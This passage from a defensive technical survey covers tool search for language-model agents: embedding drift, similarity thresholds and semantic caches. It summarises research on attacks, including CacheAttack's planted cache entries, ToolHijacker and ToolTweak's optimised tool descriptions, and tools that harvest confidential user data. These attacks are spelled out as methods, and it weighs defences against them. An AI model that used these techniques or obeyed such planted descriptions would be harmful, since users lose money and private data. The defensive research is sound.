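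Similarity scores from different embedding models are not on the same scale. *LaCache* measured 500 pairs of paraphrased queries and found that 99% scored at least 0.84 with BGE-large, but at least 0.71 with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A threshold of 0.84 that suits BGE-large would therefore reject many good matches after a switch to the smaller model. *PoTAS* (2026) covers databases that mix embeddings from an old and a new model, where merging results by raw score works badly if the two score distributions differ.

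Some teams avoid re-embedding everything by translating new queries into the old model's space. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) cites one such method, Drift-Adapter, which keeps 95% to 99% of the top-ten recall of a full re-embedding and loses the remaining results without warning.

Han (2026), in *Where Post-Training Quantization Breaks Text Embedders*, compressed five embedding models by storing their weights with fewer bits. One of the three test collections consisted of agent skills, with 4,392 queries and 6,006 skills. At 4 bits per weight, the standard quality score changed by less than one point on average, but 13% to 22% of each top ten changed. Nearly all the results that dropped out were irrelevant, so losing them barely affected the score. It matters for security which irrelevant tools replace them, because the top ten may now include a refund tool that was never there before. At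 2 bits, one model kept 66% of its quality and three kept less than 2%.

Developers can also compress the stored vectors. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) gives the example of an index of a million texts. Cutting each vector from 1,024 numbers to 128 and storing each number in one byte shrank the index from 4.10 GB to 0.13 GB and did not change the order of two sample results. Storing each number in one bit shrank the index to 0.02 GB, but the query and the relevant text received identical codes. The distance between two 128-bit codes has 129 possible values, so close neighbours tie and their order is arbitrary.

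Approximate search saves time in large vector databases by checking only part of the index, but it can miss the best match. A tool catalogue rarely needs this shortcut. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026), exact search took 56 seconds for 20,000 requests over up to 20,000 stored entries, an average of under 3 milliseconds per request.

### Source-style collapse

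Fine-tuning an embedding model on requests paired with tools usually improves tool search, but it can also make the search depend on one style of request. *When Tool-Backed Skill Retrieval Fails* (Liu, James and colleagues, August 2026) reported an extreme case on ToolRet, the tool-search benchmark from the previous section. ToolRet draws its requests from many older datasets.

The embedding model BGE-M3 was fine-tuned on 1,100 requests, nearly all in the long, task-like style of the ToolBench dataset. It then ranked the right tool in the top 20 for 91.8% of requests in that style, but for only 8.3% of requests from UltraTool, 0.7% from APIGen and none from ToolACE. The tools were the same throughout. APIGen's requests shared more words with the right tools than the training requests did, so a lack of matching vocabulary does not explain the failure.

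On a mixed stream of 4,996 requests, the fine-tuned model found a correct tool for 22.3%, compared with 73.7% for the original BGE-M3. A developer who tested only on requests like the training data would have seen an improvement and shipped a search that failed on most other requests.

Hybrid search, which combined BM25 with the collapsed model, found the right tool for 54.2% of requests on the five worst-hit sources, while BM25 alone found it for 59.4%. Training on requests from all the sources worked much better, reaching 85.2% on the mixed stream. Liu and colleagues also built a router that compares the vocabulary of incoming requests with that of the training data and sends unfamiliar traffic to the broadly trained model. It reached 86.1%, less than a point higher, so most developers can skip the router and train on varied requests. Where that isn't possible, a small amount of matching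 data helps a lot. Using 20 examples raised the figure for APIGen from 0.7% to 93.2%.

When the language model writes the search text, replacing that model with a newer one changes the style of every query at once. This could trigger the same collapse even if the catalogue and the embedding model stay the same, and the agent would then choose among 20 wrong tools.

### Setting a score threshold

Developers of routers and caches usually guard against bad matches with a similarity threshold. This rejects requests that resemble nothing in the catalogue but does little when two options score well. In Aurelio's router example, a threshold of 0.8 would accept either route for the greeting that mentioned politics, and only the 0.024 margin between the two routes' scores shows how close the decision was.

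Frias found thresholds between 0.30 and 0.95 in real software, and tested five of them with nine embedding configurations on two tasks. The median accuracy at separating texts that agreed from texts that conflicted was 0.525, where guessing scores 0.5, and no combination exceeded 0.700. The best threshold also moved by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on how many words the two texts shared, and the software doing the check does not measure that overlap.

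Semantic caches provide the best data on the drawbacks of a strict threshold. Xin and Abouelseoud point out that a question about pausing a subscription closely resembles one about cancelling it, which shows why similarity can't determine whether an old answer fits a new question. They replayed 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 web searches through a cache at several thresholds. The last column is their error rate divided by their hit rate.

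| Requests | Threshold | Served from cache | Wrong answers, share of all requests | Wrong answers, share of cache hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11% |
| Chat prompts | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.16% | 7% |
| Chat prompts | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.68% | 7% |
| Web searches | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40% |
| Web searches | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.66% | 17% |
| Web searches | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.37% | 13% |

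For the chat prompts, raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the cache's usefulness but barely changed the share of wrong hits. The true error rates are probably lower, since a human check found the benchmarks' labels unreliable for very similar pairs. But the pattern agrees with the explanation in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026): the scores of right and wrong matches overlap so much that a single threshold either lets through too many errors or loses most of the hits.

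A cache can instead learn a separate threshold for each stored entry, as vCache does. This keeps errors low but produces few hits. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026), with errors limited to 1%, vCache served about 7% of chat prompts and 5% of web searches from the cache. An improved method served about 9% and 12%, respectively.

A cross-encoder can also check the doubtful matches, which were those scoring between 0.80 and 0.97 in Xin and Abouelseoud's tests. An off-the-shelf cross-encoder raised the hit rate for chat prompts by 1 to 3 percentage points at the same error rate, but it did worse than a simple threshold on web searches. After fine-tuning on each dataset's own doubtful matches, it beat the threshold at all 18 settings they tested. Each check took about 33 milliseconds. However, fine-tuning made results worse on customer-support traffic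 that spanned several years, because the share of correct matches changed over time.

### Deliberate collisions in a semantic cache

The errors described so far are accidental, but Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker can cause them on purpose. They presented the attack, CacheAttack, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

Zhang and colleagues begin their argument with hash functions, which turn any text into a short code. A secure hash function has the avalanche effect: changing one character changes the whole code unpredictably, so an attacker who narrowly misses a target learns nothing about how to get closer. A semantic cache, by contrast, needs similar requests to produce similar keys, or it would seldom match anything. They conclude that this similarity makes the cache easy to attack as well as useful.

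A bound supports this claim. Suppose a cached answer matches a share *h* of requests but is correct for only a share *c*. Then at least $1-c/h$ of the matches are wrong. If the answer is correct for 20% of requests and matches 25%, at least a fifth of the matches are errors. The bound follows from counting and doesn't prove that an attacker can make a request with an unrelated meaning match. The attack is practical because similarity rises gradually, so an attacker can change a word, keep the change if the score goes up, and repeat.

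In this threat model, the attacker is an ordinary customer of a service whose customers share one cache. The attacker can send prompts, read the replies and measure how long they take, but doesn't know the service's embedding model or threshold and can't edit the cache. The attacker chooses a prompt they expect a victim to send.

The attacker writes a prompt that leads the agent to produce a harmful response, then adds a suffix to the prompt. A program swaps tokens in the suffix to bring the whole prompt's embedding close to that of the victim's prompt. It chooses the swaps using gradients from a public embedding model on the attacker's own computer. It also favours text that a language model rates as probable, since filters look for gibberish. The program stops after at most 1,000 steps.

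The attacker then sends the finished prompt, which the service answers and stores. Next, the attacker sends the victim's prompt and times the reply to see whether the two match, since cached replies arrive faster. In CacheAttack-1, one version of the attack, the attacker tests every candidate against the real service, which is slow because old entries have to expire between tests. In CacheAttack-2, the attacker tests candidates on a local copy first and sends only the promising ones to the service.

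The main test used the open-source cache GPTCache with a threshold of 0.8, the embedding model E5-small and the language model Qwen3-8B. CacheAttack-1 made 86.9% of the victims' prompts match a planted entry, and 81.1% of the prompts received the harmful response. For the faster CacheAttack-2, these figures were 83.1% and 77.1%. Without an attack, no prompt matched a planted entry. On commercial services, CacheAttack-1 made 80.6% of prompts match a planted entry on AWS Bedrock and 88.3% on Microsoft's Azure.

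Zhang and colleagues also attacked a cache of tool calls. The victim's request matched the planted entry 90.6% of the time, and the share of requests that led to the right tool fell from 93.2% to 8.7%. The remaining 8.7% is almost exactly what we would expect if every hit ran the wrong tool and every miss was handled as normal. A hit skips the model, so the model had no chance to correct the mistake.

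The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the service uses. Suffixes prepared and tested on the same model matched 92% to 94% of the time. Suffixes prepared on one of four small models and tested on another matched 50% to 87% of the time, most often between models with similar designs and training.

In one case study, a financial agent running on Qwen3-32B could place stock orders. The attacker sent a prompt that led it to sell 5,000 shares of a stock, and the cache stored the response with the order inside it. A victim then asked a harmless question about market news. The question matched the planted entry, and the agent sold the shares from the victim's account. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, because the agent used the victim's authority to carry out the attacker's plan.

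Later work confirms that the attack works with newer language models. *LaCache*, from August 2026, reports a hit rate of 80% with a version of Qwen3.6 and a larger embedding model, BGE-large. However, all the embedding models in these tests are of the older kind. Li and colleagues studied a related attack, planting passages in a document index, and found it less effective against embedding models derived from large language models. Passages prepared on a different model mostly failed. Collisions may therefore be harder to produce in a cache that uses a current embedding model. But those results come from document search, where a planted passage must compete with others for a place in the top ten, and a cache with a low similarity threshold is an easier target.

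### Defences for shared caches

Zhang and colleagues tried adding a secret random string to every prompt before embedding it, which they call key salting. This lowered the attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points, and more than half of the attacks still succeeded. They also considered refusing to store improbable-looking text, but the attacker's search already avoids such text. Giving each user a separate cache stops one user from attacking another through it, but reduces the number of cache hits.

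*Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, September 2026), by an overlapping group of researchers, compared more defences, each set to reject 5% of legitimate hits. It tested them against optimised suffixes like CacheAttack's and against fluent prompts that restate the victim's question and steer the model towards a wrong answer.

| Defence | Optimised suffixes blocked | Fluent prompts blocked | Added time per hit |
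|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 95.5% | 24.0% | none |
| Rejecting improbable text | 42.5% | 4.6% | 79 ms |
| Key salting | 100% | 37.5% | none |
| *LaCache* | 100% | 39.3% | 109 ms |
| A language model as judge | 100% | 72.3% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion Gain with Answer Check | 98.2% | 82.0% | 0.02 ms |

Key salting looks far better here than in the CacheAttack tests, probably because the group chose a new threshold for the salted scores instead of keeping 0.8.

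The last defence, their own, uses two checks. A planted prompt restates a question and adds text that controls the answer. Deletion Gain removes parts of the stored prompt and measures whether the rest is more similar to the victim's question. Deleting the added text from a planted prompt raises the similarity, whereas deleting words from an honest paraphrase usually lowers it. The Answer Check then tests whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer, so that a harmless addition, such as a request for brevity, doesn't cause a rejection. On real prompts, the defence rejected 3.5% of cache hits for web searches and 30.6% for chat, although most of the rejected chat hits were wrong matches anyway.

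*LaCache* generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer and compares them with the start of the stored one. In its own tests, this cut the CacheAttack hit rate from about 80% to 1% or less and kept roughly 90% of legitimate hits. An attacker can respond by putting a correct answer first and the harmful part after it, which succeeded in 17% of attempts. Tool calls may be especially vulnerable, since two plans can begin with the same 20 tokens and differ only in a later order number or amount.

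These defences are good enough for cached answers to general questions, but blocking 82% of attacks is not enough when the cache can trigger refunds.

### A procedure for privileged tools

Developers can find the requests most sensitive to small changes in wording by collecting real requests from the logs, labelling each with the right tool, and plotting their margins. A request's margin is the best score among the harmless tools minus the best score among the privileged ones. When the margin is near zero, changing a few words can make the agent pay money instead of reading a record. The labelling takes time, but this step doesn't make the search lose any matches. It often reveals pairs of tools whose descriptions should be rewritten, or privileged tools that should be kept out of the search.

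Testers can write ten or twenty rewordings of each request whose margin is near zero and record how far the margin moves. If the shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 2% of rewordings will switch a request with a margin of 0.02 to a different action.

**Set a score threshold and a minimum margin.** The program runs the leading tool only if

$$s_1\ge\tau\quad\text{and}\quad s_1-s_2\ge\mu$$

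where $s_1$ is its score, $s_2$ is the best score among tools of the other class (privileged or harmless), $\tau$ is the threshold and $\mu$ the minimum margin. Two harmless tools can swap places without consequences, so the margin between them doesn't need a limit. With $\tau$ = 0.80 and $\mu$ = 0.05, the shop request passes on score, at 0.96, and fails on margin, at 0.024.

The drawback is that some requests fail even though the right tool ranked first. Developers have to count these failures on their own labelled data, and the number can rise steeply, as the cache results above show. The test data should come from people who did not build the system. One of Frias's attempted repairs scored 0.750 on the data used to develop it but 0.533, close to guessing, on texts written in a separate session. Developers also need to set the limits again after any change to the embedding model, its compression,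 the descriptions, or the language model that writes the queries.

When either test fails, the program should ask the user what they want. It can offer two buttons, one for the order's status and one for a refund, so that the reply doesn't go through another similarity search. Each question adds a step for the user. A shop can roughly halve the number of questions by asking only when the refund tool ranks first, since looking up an order does no harm if the customer wanted something else. In an agent where the model picks from several tools, ordinary code can run the same test after the model has chosen `issue_refund`. The program still has to check permissions before issuing a refund, because the user's answer only shows what they want, and a thief could press the refund button too.

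**Keeping a separate cache for each user** removes every match between different customers, including the legitimate ones that make a shared cache worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues expect more model calls, higher costs and duplicate entries, but give no figure. A service can measure the loss by replaying its logs with and without the separation. It could compromise by sharing answers that are the same for everyone, such as opening hours, and keeping everything that depends on an account private. Separation doesn't stop an attacker who gets text into the victim's own session, for example through an email that the agent reads and turns into a request.

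**Caches should not replay privileged calls.** Even when no attacker caused a match, it can be out of date. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache for agents and found that loosening its safety limits raised the hit rate to about 85% but produced 100 to 536 outdated answers per 10,000 queries. Repeating a refund is worse than giving an outdated answer about an order, because it costs money. Code should therefore inspect each plan before storing it and leave out any that contains a privileged tool. If one request in fifty leads to a privileged call, this rule lowers the hit rate by at most two percentage points. It would have kept the financial agent's sell order out of the cache.

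## Guarding against tool descriptions written to be chosen

While the customer in the cache attack manipulated the wording of requests, a tool's publisher can manipulate the description that requests are compared with. The description stays in the catalogue and is compared with every user's requests, so clever wording can affect people whose sessions the publisher never touches. For an agent to use the tool, the description has to get it retrieved and then selected.

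### ToolHijacker

Shi and colleagues presented ToolHijacker, an attack on both stages, at the security conference NDSS in February 2026. Their paper, *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, is also the source of the selection prompt in the first section. The attacker publishes one malicious tool on an open tool hub, aiming to have agents choose it for a particular task, such as finding products for a shopper. The attacker knows the task but not how users will word their requests. They can't see the other tools in the catalogue, the embedding model, the language model or the value of *k*, and they can't send the agent test requests.

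The attacker therefore builds a stand-in for the whole system and practises on that. A language model invents five sample requests for the task, and the attacker adds some made-up tools, an embedding model and a language model. The aim is a description that wins as many sample requests as possible:

$$\max_{m_t}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[E'\big(q_i,\ R'_k(q_i;\,T'\cup\{t\})\big)=t\Big]$$

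Here $t$ is the malicious tool, $m_t$ is its description, and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ are the sample requests. $T'$ is the stand-in catalogue, $R'_k$ is the search with the stand-in embedding model, and $E'$ is the stand-in language model. The bracket equals 1 if $E'$ chooses $t$ and 0 otherwise.

This is hard to solve directly, because the total changes only when a choice flips, so a small improvement in wording usually leaves no trace. ToolHijacker gets round the problem by splitting the description into a retrieval part *r* and a selection part *s*, each with its own objective. The retrieval part should bring the description's embedding close to the embeddings of the sample requests:

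$$\max_{r}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{sim}\big(\phi'(q_i),\ \phi'(r\oplus s)\big)$$

where $\phi'$ is the stand-in embedding model and $r\oplus s$ means *r* followed by *s*. The selection part should make the stand-in model choose the tool from a list that already includes it:

$$\max_{s}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[E'(q_i,\ D_i\cup\{t\})=t\big]$$

where $D_i$ is a set of four competing tools.

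In the version of the attack that needs less computation, a language model writes *r* in a single pass, as a general description of a tool that could serve all the sample requests. A loop then produces *s*. In each round, a language model proposes two variants of each candidate text, and the program tests every variant on the stand-in model with all five requests. The program keeps up to ten of the best variants and gives their results to the language model for the next round. The loop stops when one text makes the stand-in model choose the attacker's tool for all five requests, which takes about 18 model queries on average.

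The other version swaps individual tokens using gradients from models with public weights, much as CacheAttack does, and takes about eight hours on one A800 GPU. Its scoring penalizes unnatural text. When Shi and colleagues removed that penalty, the success rate fell from 95% to 5%, so even this version depends on text that reads fairly normally.

The sample selection text in Shi and colleagues' conference slides begins with an order to output the tool's name and ends with an order to prefer the tool for all queries, although the paper describes the finished texts as free of obvious instructions.

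### Why the attack needs both parts

Shi and colleagues tested the attack on two catalogues, MetaTool with 199 tools and ToolBench with 9,650. For each, they chose ten tasks and wrote 100 requests per task. They attacked eight language models and four embedding models, with *k* = 5. When the attacker practised on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o chose the malicious tool for 96.7% of requests on MetaTool and 88.2% on ToolBench. Without an attack, it picked a suitable tool for more than 98% of requests on both. On ToolBench, a single planted description reached the top five 96.1% of the time against 9,650 legitimate ones. Claude 3 Haiku was the most resistant model, but it still chose the malicious tool for at least 74% of requests.

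Shi and colleagues also tested the two parts separately, using the cheaper version on one MetaTool task with GPT-4o.

| Description contains | Search returned the tool | Model chose the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |
| Retrieval part only | 100% | 5% |
| Selection part only | 65% | 63% |

The success rate is the chance that the search returns the tool, multiplied by the chance that the model then picks it. With the selection part alone, the model picks the tool 63/65, or 97%, of the time once the search returns it. The retrieval part alone always gets the tool onto the list, but the model rarely picks it because the legitimate tools on the list also suit the task. Five ordinary, hand-written prompt injections succeeded on only 1% to 28% of requests on MetaTool, because text about ignoring earlier instructions doesn't resemble a shopping request and the search seldom returns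 it.

In principle, a defender has to stop the attack at only one of the two stages, retrieval or selection. Retrieval is harder to defend because the part of the description written for it can accurately describe what the tool does, and the search is meant to return such tools. Returning fewer tools hardly helps. When the search returned only one tool (*k* = 1), it was the malicious one for 89% of requests, and the model chose it each time. Defences against wording are therefore more likely to work at the selection stage.

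The attack is also easy to miss in testing. The same malicious tool was chosen for none of the 900 requests for the other nine tasks, so a developer whose test set doesn't include the captured task would see only normal results.

### Descriptions that only persuade

Attackers can influence which tool a model chooses without giving it commands. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of identical tools and edited the description of one. They ran 258 requests with the tools in both orders, because order alone has a large effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first for 80.2% of requests and the other for 13.6%.

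When a tool's description called it the most effective for its purpose and said models should call it whenever possible, both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used it more than seven times as often as an identical tool without that sentence. The second part is arguably an instruction, but the claim of effectiveness alone still produced ratios of 4.4 to 1 with GPT-4.1 and 3.2 to 1 with Qwen2.5-7B. With GPT-4.1, saying that the tool was actively maintained worked about as well, at 4.3 to 1, and mentioning a famous company or person raised use slightly. Combining several edits raised use more than elevenfold with both models. None of these claims reflected a difference in what the tools did.

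*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for such wording. The attacker is an ordinary vendor in a tool marketplace who can see rival descriptions, a sample of requests and statistics on how often agents use each tool. A language model proposes a new name and description, a program measures how often agents choose the tool across 100 requests, and the model uses the result to write the next version. After ten rounds, the program keeps the best version.

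Five suitable tools competed for each task, so an equal share of selections was 20%. ToolTweak raised the average share to 81.6% with DeepSeek Chat, but only to 34.0% with Llama 3.1 8B. A fixed boast copied onto every description did better than ToolTweak on five of the six models, reaching 89.5% with Grok 3 Mini. However, ToolTweak's automated wording survives defences better. Names also mattered. When two tools were identical except that one name ended in 1 and the other in 2, models strongly favoured one of them.

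Neither study included a retrieval stage, so the figures measure how well persuasive text works once the model can see it. To attack a large catalogue, the vendor would also need text that gets the tool retrieved, as the retrieval part of ToolHijacker does. A plain summary of the tool's purpose is often enough.

A vendor who wins business this way harms competitors more than users. Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, used similar methods for theft. Their malicious tool does some useful work, but its argument list asks for personal details. A language model writes batches of names, descriptions and argument lists, and a program ranks each version by

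$$p+\lambda\,(p-p_0)$$

where *p* is the share of sample requests it wins, $p_0$ is the share won by the version it came from, and $\lambda$ sets how much improvement counts. The best versions become the parents of the next batch.

In ten simulated workplaces, from finance to healthcare, an attacker who knew the field and the agent's other tools got agents to call the malicious tool in 81% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and about 95% with Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B. Without that knowledge, the rates were 23% for GPT-4o-mini, 39% for Qwen2.5, 77% for Llama 3.3 and 83% for Gemma 3. Refining the description over repeated rounds added fairly little for an informed attacker, since asking a language model for an attractive description and using it unrefined already gave rates of 72% to 90%.

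The agents had an invented user's name, address and other details, which their system prompt marked as confidential. Nearly every time an agent called the malicious tool, it filled in the details anyway. The three open models still completed at least 97% of their tasks, so a user would have had little reason for suspicion. When the lookups ran through MCP, an informed attacker's success rate fell from about 95% to between 84% and 89% with the three open models, and stayed at 81% with GPT-4o-mini.

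All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may be quite different for the models of late 2026. Greater capability didn't protect the older models. On MetaTool, the version of ToolHijacker that needs less computation got its tool chosen for 96.7% of requests with GPT-4o and 91.0% with GPT-3.5, and it succeeded more often against Claude 3.5 Sonnet than against the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Later training may have taught models to discount boasts in tool descriptions, but it can't have taught them which boasts are true, because the prompt doesn't contain the information needed to tell. Developers should repeat the tests with the model they run.

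### Tools that attach themselves to other tools

A malicious tool can succeed by getting the agent to call it alongside a popular tool, without replacing that tool. In *Les Dissonances*, also presented at NDSS in 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues studied tools described as preparing another tool's input or checking its output. They call the attack cross-tool harvesting and polluting, because the added tool can collect private data from the task or corrupt the results.

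In one example, an agent uses a tool that fetches financial news from Yahoo. The tool needs a company's stock ticker, such as AAPL for Apple, but users usually give the company's name. Li and colleagues added a tool advertised as converting names to tickers, and the agent called it just before the news tool. The agent's model, GPT-4o-mini, already knew the tickers and had managed without help. In another example, a tool advertised as formatting searches for a YouTube tool did so correctly unless the search concerned a particular political candidate. For those searches, the publisher's server replaced the search terms with ones about a scandal.

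An automatic scanner then built malicious helpers for 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents. The helpers got into the sequence of calls for at least 75% of the tools. Of those tools, they harvested data from 72% and polluted the results of 68%, so each attack worked on roughly half of all the tools. Existing protections for agents didn't stop the attacks.

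A test that only checks whether the agent called the right tool would miss these attacks, because the agent does call it. The test has to compare the whole sequence of calls with what the task needed. Reviewing descriptions may also miss them. Some toolkits load the descriptions of their individual tools from the publisher's server when the agent starts, so the text the model receives can differ from the text a reviewer approved.

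A malicious tool's description can do harm even if the tool never runs. The threat model in *MindGuard* (2025) covers descriptions that lead the model to call a legitimate tool the user didn't ask for, or to call the right tool with the wrong arguments. In the shop, a parcel-tracking tool from an outside publisher might carry text that changes the amount the model enters in `issue_refund`, and the call log would show only the shop's own tools.

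### Why filters miss these descriptions

Shi and colleagues found that ToolHijacker usually succeeded even against models trained to ignore instructions in the wrong place. StruQ fine-tunes a model to follow only the trusted part of its prompt and treat everything else as data. The version of ToolHijacker that needs less computation still got a StruQ model to choose the attacker's tool for 99.6% of requests on MetaTool and 90.8% on ToolBench. SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer safe responses over hijacked ones, did slightly better, with attack success rates of 97.5% and 86.9%.

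Separating instructions from data probably fails here because the trusted instruction is to compare the tool descriptions and choose one. A model can treat a description purely as data and still let it influence the choice.

Other defences try to detect malicious descriptions before they reach the agent's model. A known-answer check tells a detection model to repeat a secret phrase, then gives it the suspect text. If the reply omits the phrase, the text probably contained an instruction that the detection model followed instead. DataSentinel is a version of this check with a specially trained detection model. Perplexity filters use a language model to measure how improbable a text is, either as a whole or in short windows, and reject the most improbable texts. Shi and colleagues tested the two checks and both kinds of perplexity filter on ten malicious descriptions of each kind in each catalogue.

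| Check | Missed, written by a language model | Missed, made by swapping tokens | Honest tools flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer | 100% | 100% | 0% to 0.01% |
| DataSentinel | 100% | 90% | 0% to 2.6% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 80% to 90% | 0.9% to 1.0% |
| Perplexity in windows | 100% | 50% to 80% | 0% to 3.0% |

With so few malicious descriptions, each one changes the detection rate by ten percentage points, so the exact rates mean little. But none of the checks caught any descriptions from the less demanding version of the attack. On ToolBench, the ordinary perplexity filter caught one in ten token-swapped descriptions and also flagged about 80 legitimate tools.

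Perplexity filters also have trouble detecting ToolTweak's text. Sneh and colleagues found that malicious descriptions generated with DeepSeek and Llama 3.1 were on average slightly more probable than human-written ones, and that the two ranges overlapped almost completely. The malicious descriptions were also much longer. Length and perplexity together separated the two groups fairly well, so a simple classifier might work for a while, but an attacker could respond by asking the model for shorter text.

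Human reviewers did poorly too. Six people checked lists of 200 to 600 tools, each containing seven malicious tools from ToolHijacker, and missed at least five of the seven every time. They also flagged between 6% and 30% of the legitimate tools. The sample was small and the reviewers saw only the tools' descriptions, though many reviewers in practice see only those as well.

Warnings in the system prompt helped somewhat against attackers who didn't know the agent's field. Mo and colleagues told agents to reject tools that looked adversarial or abnormal. With Gemma 3, this cut the attack success rate from 83% to 61% for those attackers, but only from 96% to 89% for attackers who knew the field. Rewriting the user's request, another common defence against prompt injection, made almost no difference, because the malicious text isn't in the request.

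A filter for commands can catch a tool description that orders the model to ignore other tools, but not one that claims the tool is accurate, well maintained and suited to comparing products. Honest publishers often make such claims, and some of the claims are true. Li and colleagues found commands such as "ALWAYS USE THIS" in popular, harmless tools, which a strict filter would remove too.

Better detection models can't fully solve this problem. Suppose two publishers offer weather tools with the same description, and one of them also sells its users' locations. Any filter that reads only the description has to classify both tools the same way. To tell them apart, someone has to check what the tools do or who publishes them before admitting them to the catalogue.

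### Rewriting descriptions

Even if nobody can reliably spot persuasive text, the operator can remove it by rewriting every description, honest or not. Sneh and colleagues had each model rewrite all the tool descriptions in an objective style before choosing among them. They also reran ToolTweak with the rewriting in place, so that the attacker could adapt to it. The table gives the share of requests for which the models chose the attacker's tool, where a fair share is 20%.

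| Model | Fixed boast | Boast, rewritten | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, rewritten | ToolTweak, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 68.6% | 30.2% | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.4% | 37.5% | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 89.4% | 22.7% | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 56.1% | 21.3% | 48.6% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.2% | 32.7% | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% |
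| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 20.4% | 33.9% | 27.2% | 34.4% |

Rewriting tool descriptions removes most of the advantage a tool gains from crude boasts. It works less well against ToolTweak, which puts the bias into claims that look factual, so the bias survives a change of style. With DeepSeek, rewriting reduced the amount by which the attacker's share of selections exceeded 20% by about half, or by about a third once the attacker adapted. With Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, an attacker who adapted kept its full advantage.

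This test probably understates what rewriting can do, because the software rewrote only the tools' descriptions and kept their names. In one of ToolTweak's examples, a weather tool is renamed to include a claim that it is the best. An operator can also give tools plain names.

The operator can also go further than a change of style and reduce each description to fixed fields: what the tool does, what it needs, what it returns, and whether it changes anything. An outside parcel-tracking tool would then be listed as taking a tracking number, returning the delivery status and only reading data. This leaves no field for claims about quality, popularity or upkeep, or for remarks about other tools. Both the search and the model should use the new text, because the attacker would keep control of the ranking if the search still used the publisher's version.

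A language model can draft these entries, but the publisher's text it must read may contain an injection. The model should therefore work on one description at a time, without access to any tools, so that the worst outcome is a bad draft. A person can then compare the draft with the tool's argument list. This work is needed only when a description changes, so it doesn't slow down requests.

Rewriting tool descriptions in neutral language may remove the usage examples that MCP recommends, along with warnings about a tool's limits. Even a faithful paraphrase can mislead a model, as with the staff-list tool in the previous section. Rewriting also changes every description's embedding, so developers have to measure their margins again.

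Rewriting tool descriptions in plain language does nothing against some attacks. The name-to-ticker helper's description was already neutral, and agents called it because it offered a step that seemed useful. ToolHijacker's retrieval part is an ordinary summary of a tool's purpose, so rewriting would leave it mostly unchanged. Plain wording also does not stop an attacker who fills the search results with many tools.

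### Letting code choose among equivalent tools

Sneh and colleagues treat equal use of equally capable tools as the ideal. That makes sense for competition between honest vendors, but it isn't enough for security. If one of five weather tools steals data and the agent picks one at random each time, with equal probability, a user who makes ten requests has an 89% chance of having at least one go to the malicious tool ($1-0.8^{10}$).

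Shuffling the list before the model sees it is still worthwhile. Models tend to favour the first tool, so a list sorted by similarity gives the top search result a second advantage. Shuffling is easy and removes that advantage, but it doesn't stop the wording of the descriptions from influencing the model.

A stronger approach is to let the model choose what to do and have ordinary code choose whose tool does it. Suppose three publishers each offer the shop a parcel-tracking tool. The operator adds a single catalogue entry, `track_parcel`, and writes its description and argument list. When the model calls it, the code selects a publisher by a written rule, such as choosing the one the shop has a contract with or the cheapest that passed the shop's checks. The publishers' descriptions never reach the search or the model, so their wording can't affect which publisher is chosen. For these three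 tools, this also deals with the danger in *MindGuard*'s threat model.

The rule should rely on facts that publishers can't easily set, such as contracts, prices and error rates from the shop's own logs. Download counts and ratings are weaker because publishers can inflate them. An agent's past choices are worse because earlier descriptions influenced them.

A shared argument list would also have blocked much of the theft in Mo and colleagues' tests. In the shared list, `track_parcel` takes a tracking number. If one publisher's tool also has arguments for the customer's home address and date of birth, the model never sees those arguments and can't fill them in. The extra arguments are also easier to notice than a suspicious adjective, because the other two publishers' tools don't have them.

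The operator can reduce the need for helper tools by writing code that prepares the inputs to other tools. The code around the Yahoo news tool could accept a company's name and look up the ticker, and the code around the YouTube tool could accept the search terms and the number of videos as separate arguments. This code should also check that inputs have the right format. An agent would then have little need for a third-party converter, though some models may still call one if it is available.

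Someone has to decide which tools are equivalent, and they shouldn't base that decision on how similar the descriptions are, because an attacker could write a description that gets their own tool into the group. Making these decisions takes staff time, and nobody will do it for all 9,650 tools in a catalogue the size of ToolBench. Operators can start with the functions that several publishers offer and that handle private data or lead to privileged operations.

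## Keeping real tools in the search results

A single optimised description, such as ToolHijacker's, still competes with the real tools in the search results. An attacker who can publish many tools may avoid that competition by filling all *k* places in the results ($R_k(q;T)$ in the notation of the first section). Jawad and Brunel call this top-k domination.

More careful selection can't fix this, because the right tool isn't on the model's list. Suppose the shop's agent searches an open catalogue containing the shop's own `lookup_order` and thousands of outside tools. If many fake order-tracking tools push `lookup_order` into sixth place and *k* is 5, the model can call one of the fakes or call nothing. Calling nothing avoids a malicious call, but the customer still doesn't find out where the order is. In Jawad and Brunel's tests, GPT-4o called nothing for 7% of requests under attack, compared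 with 2% without an attack.

### How ToolFlood covers requests

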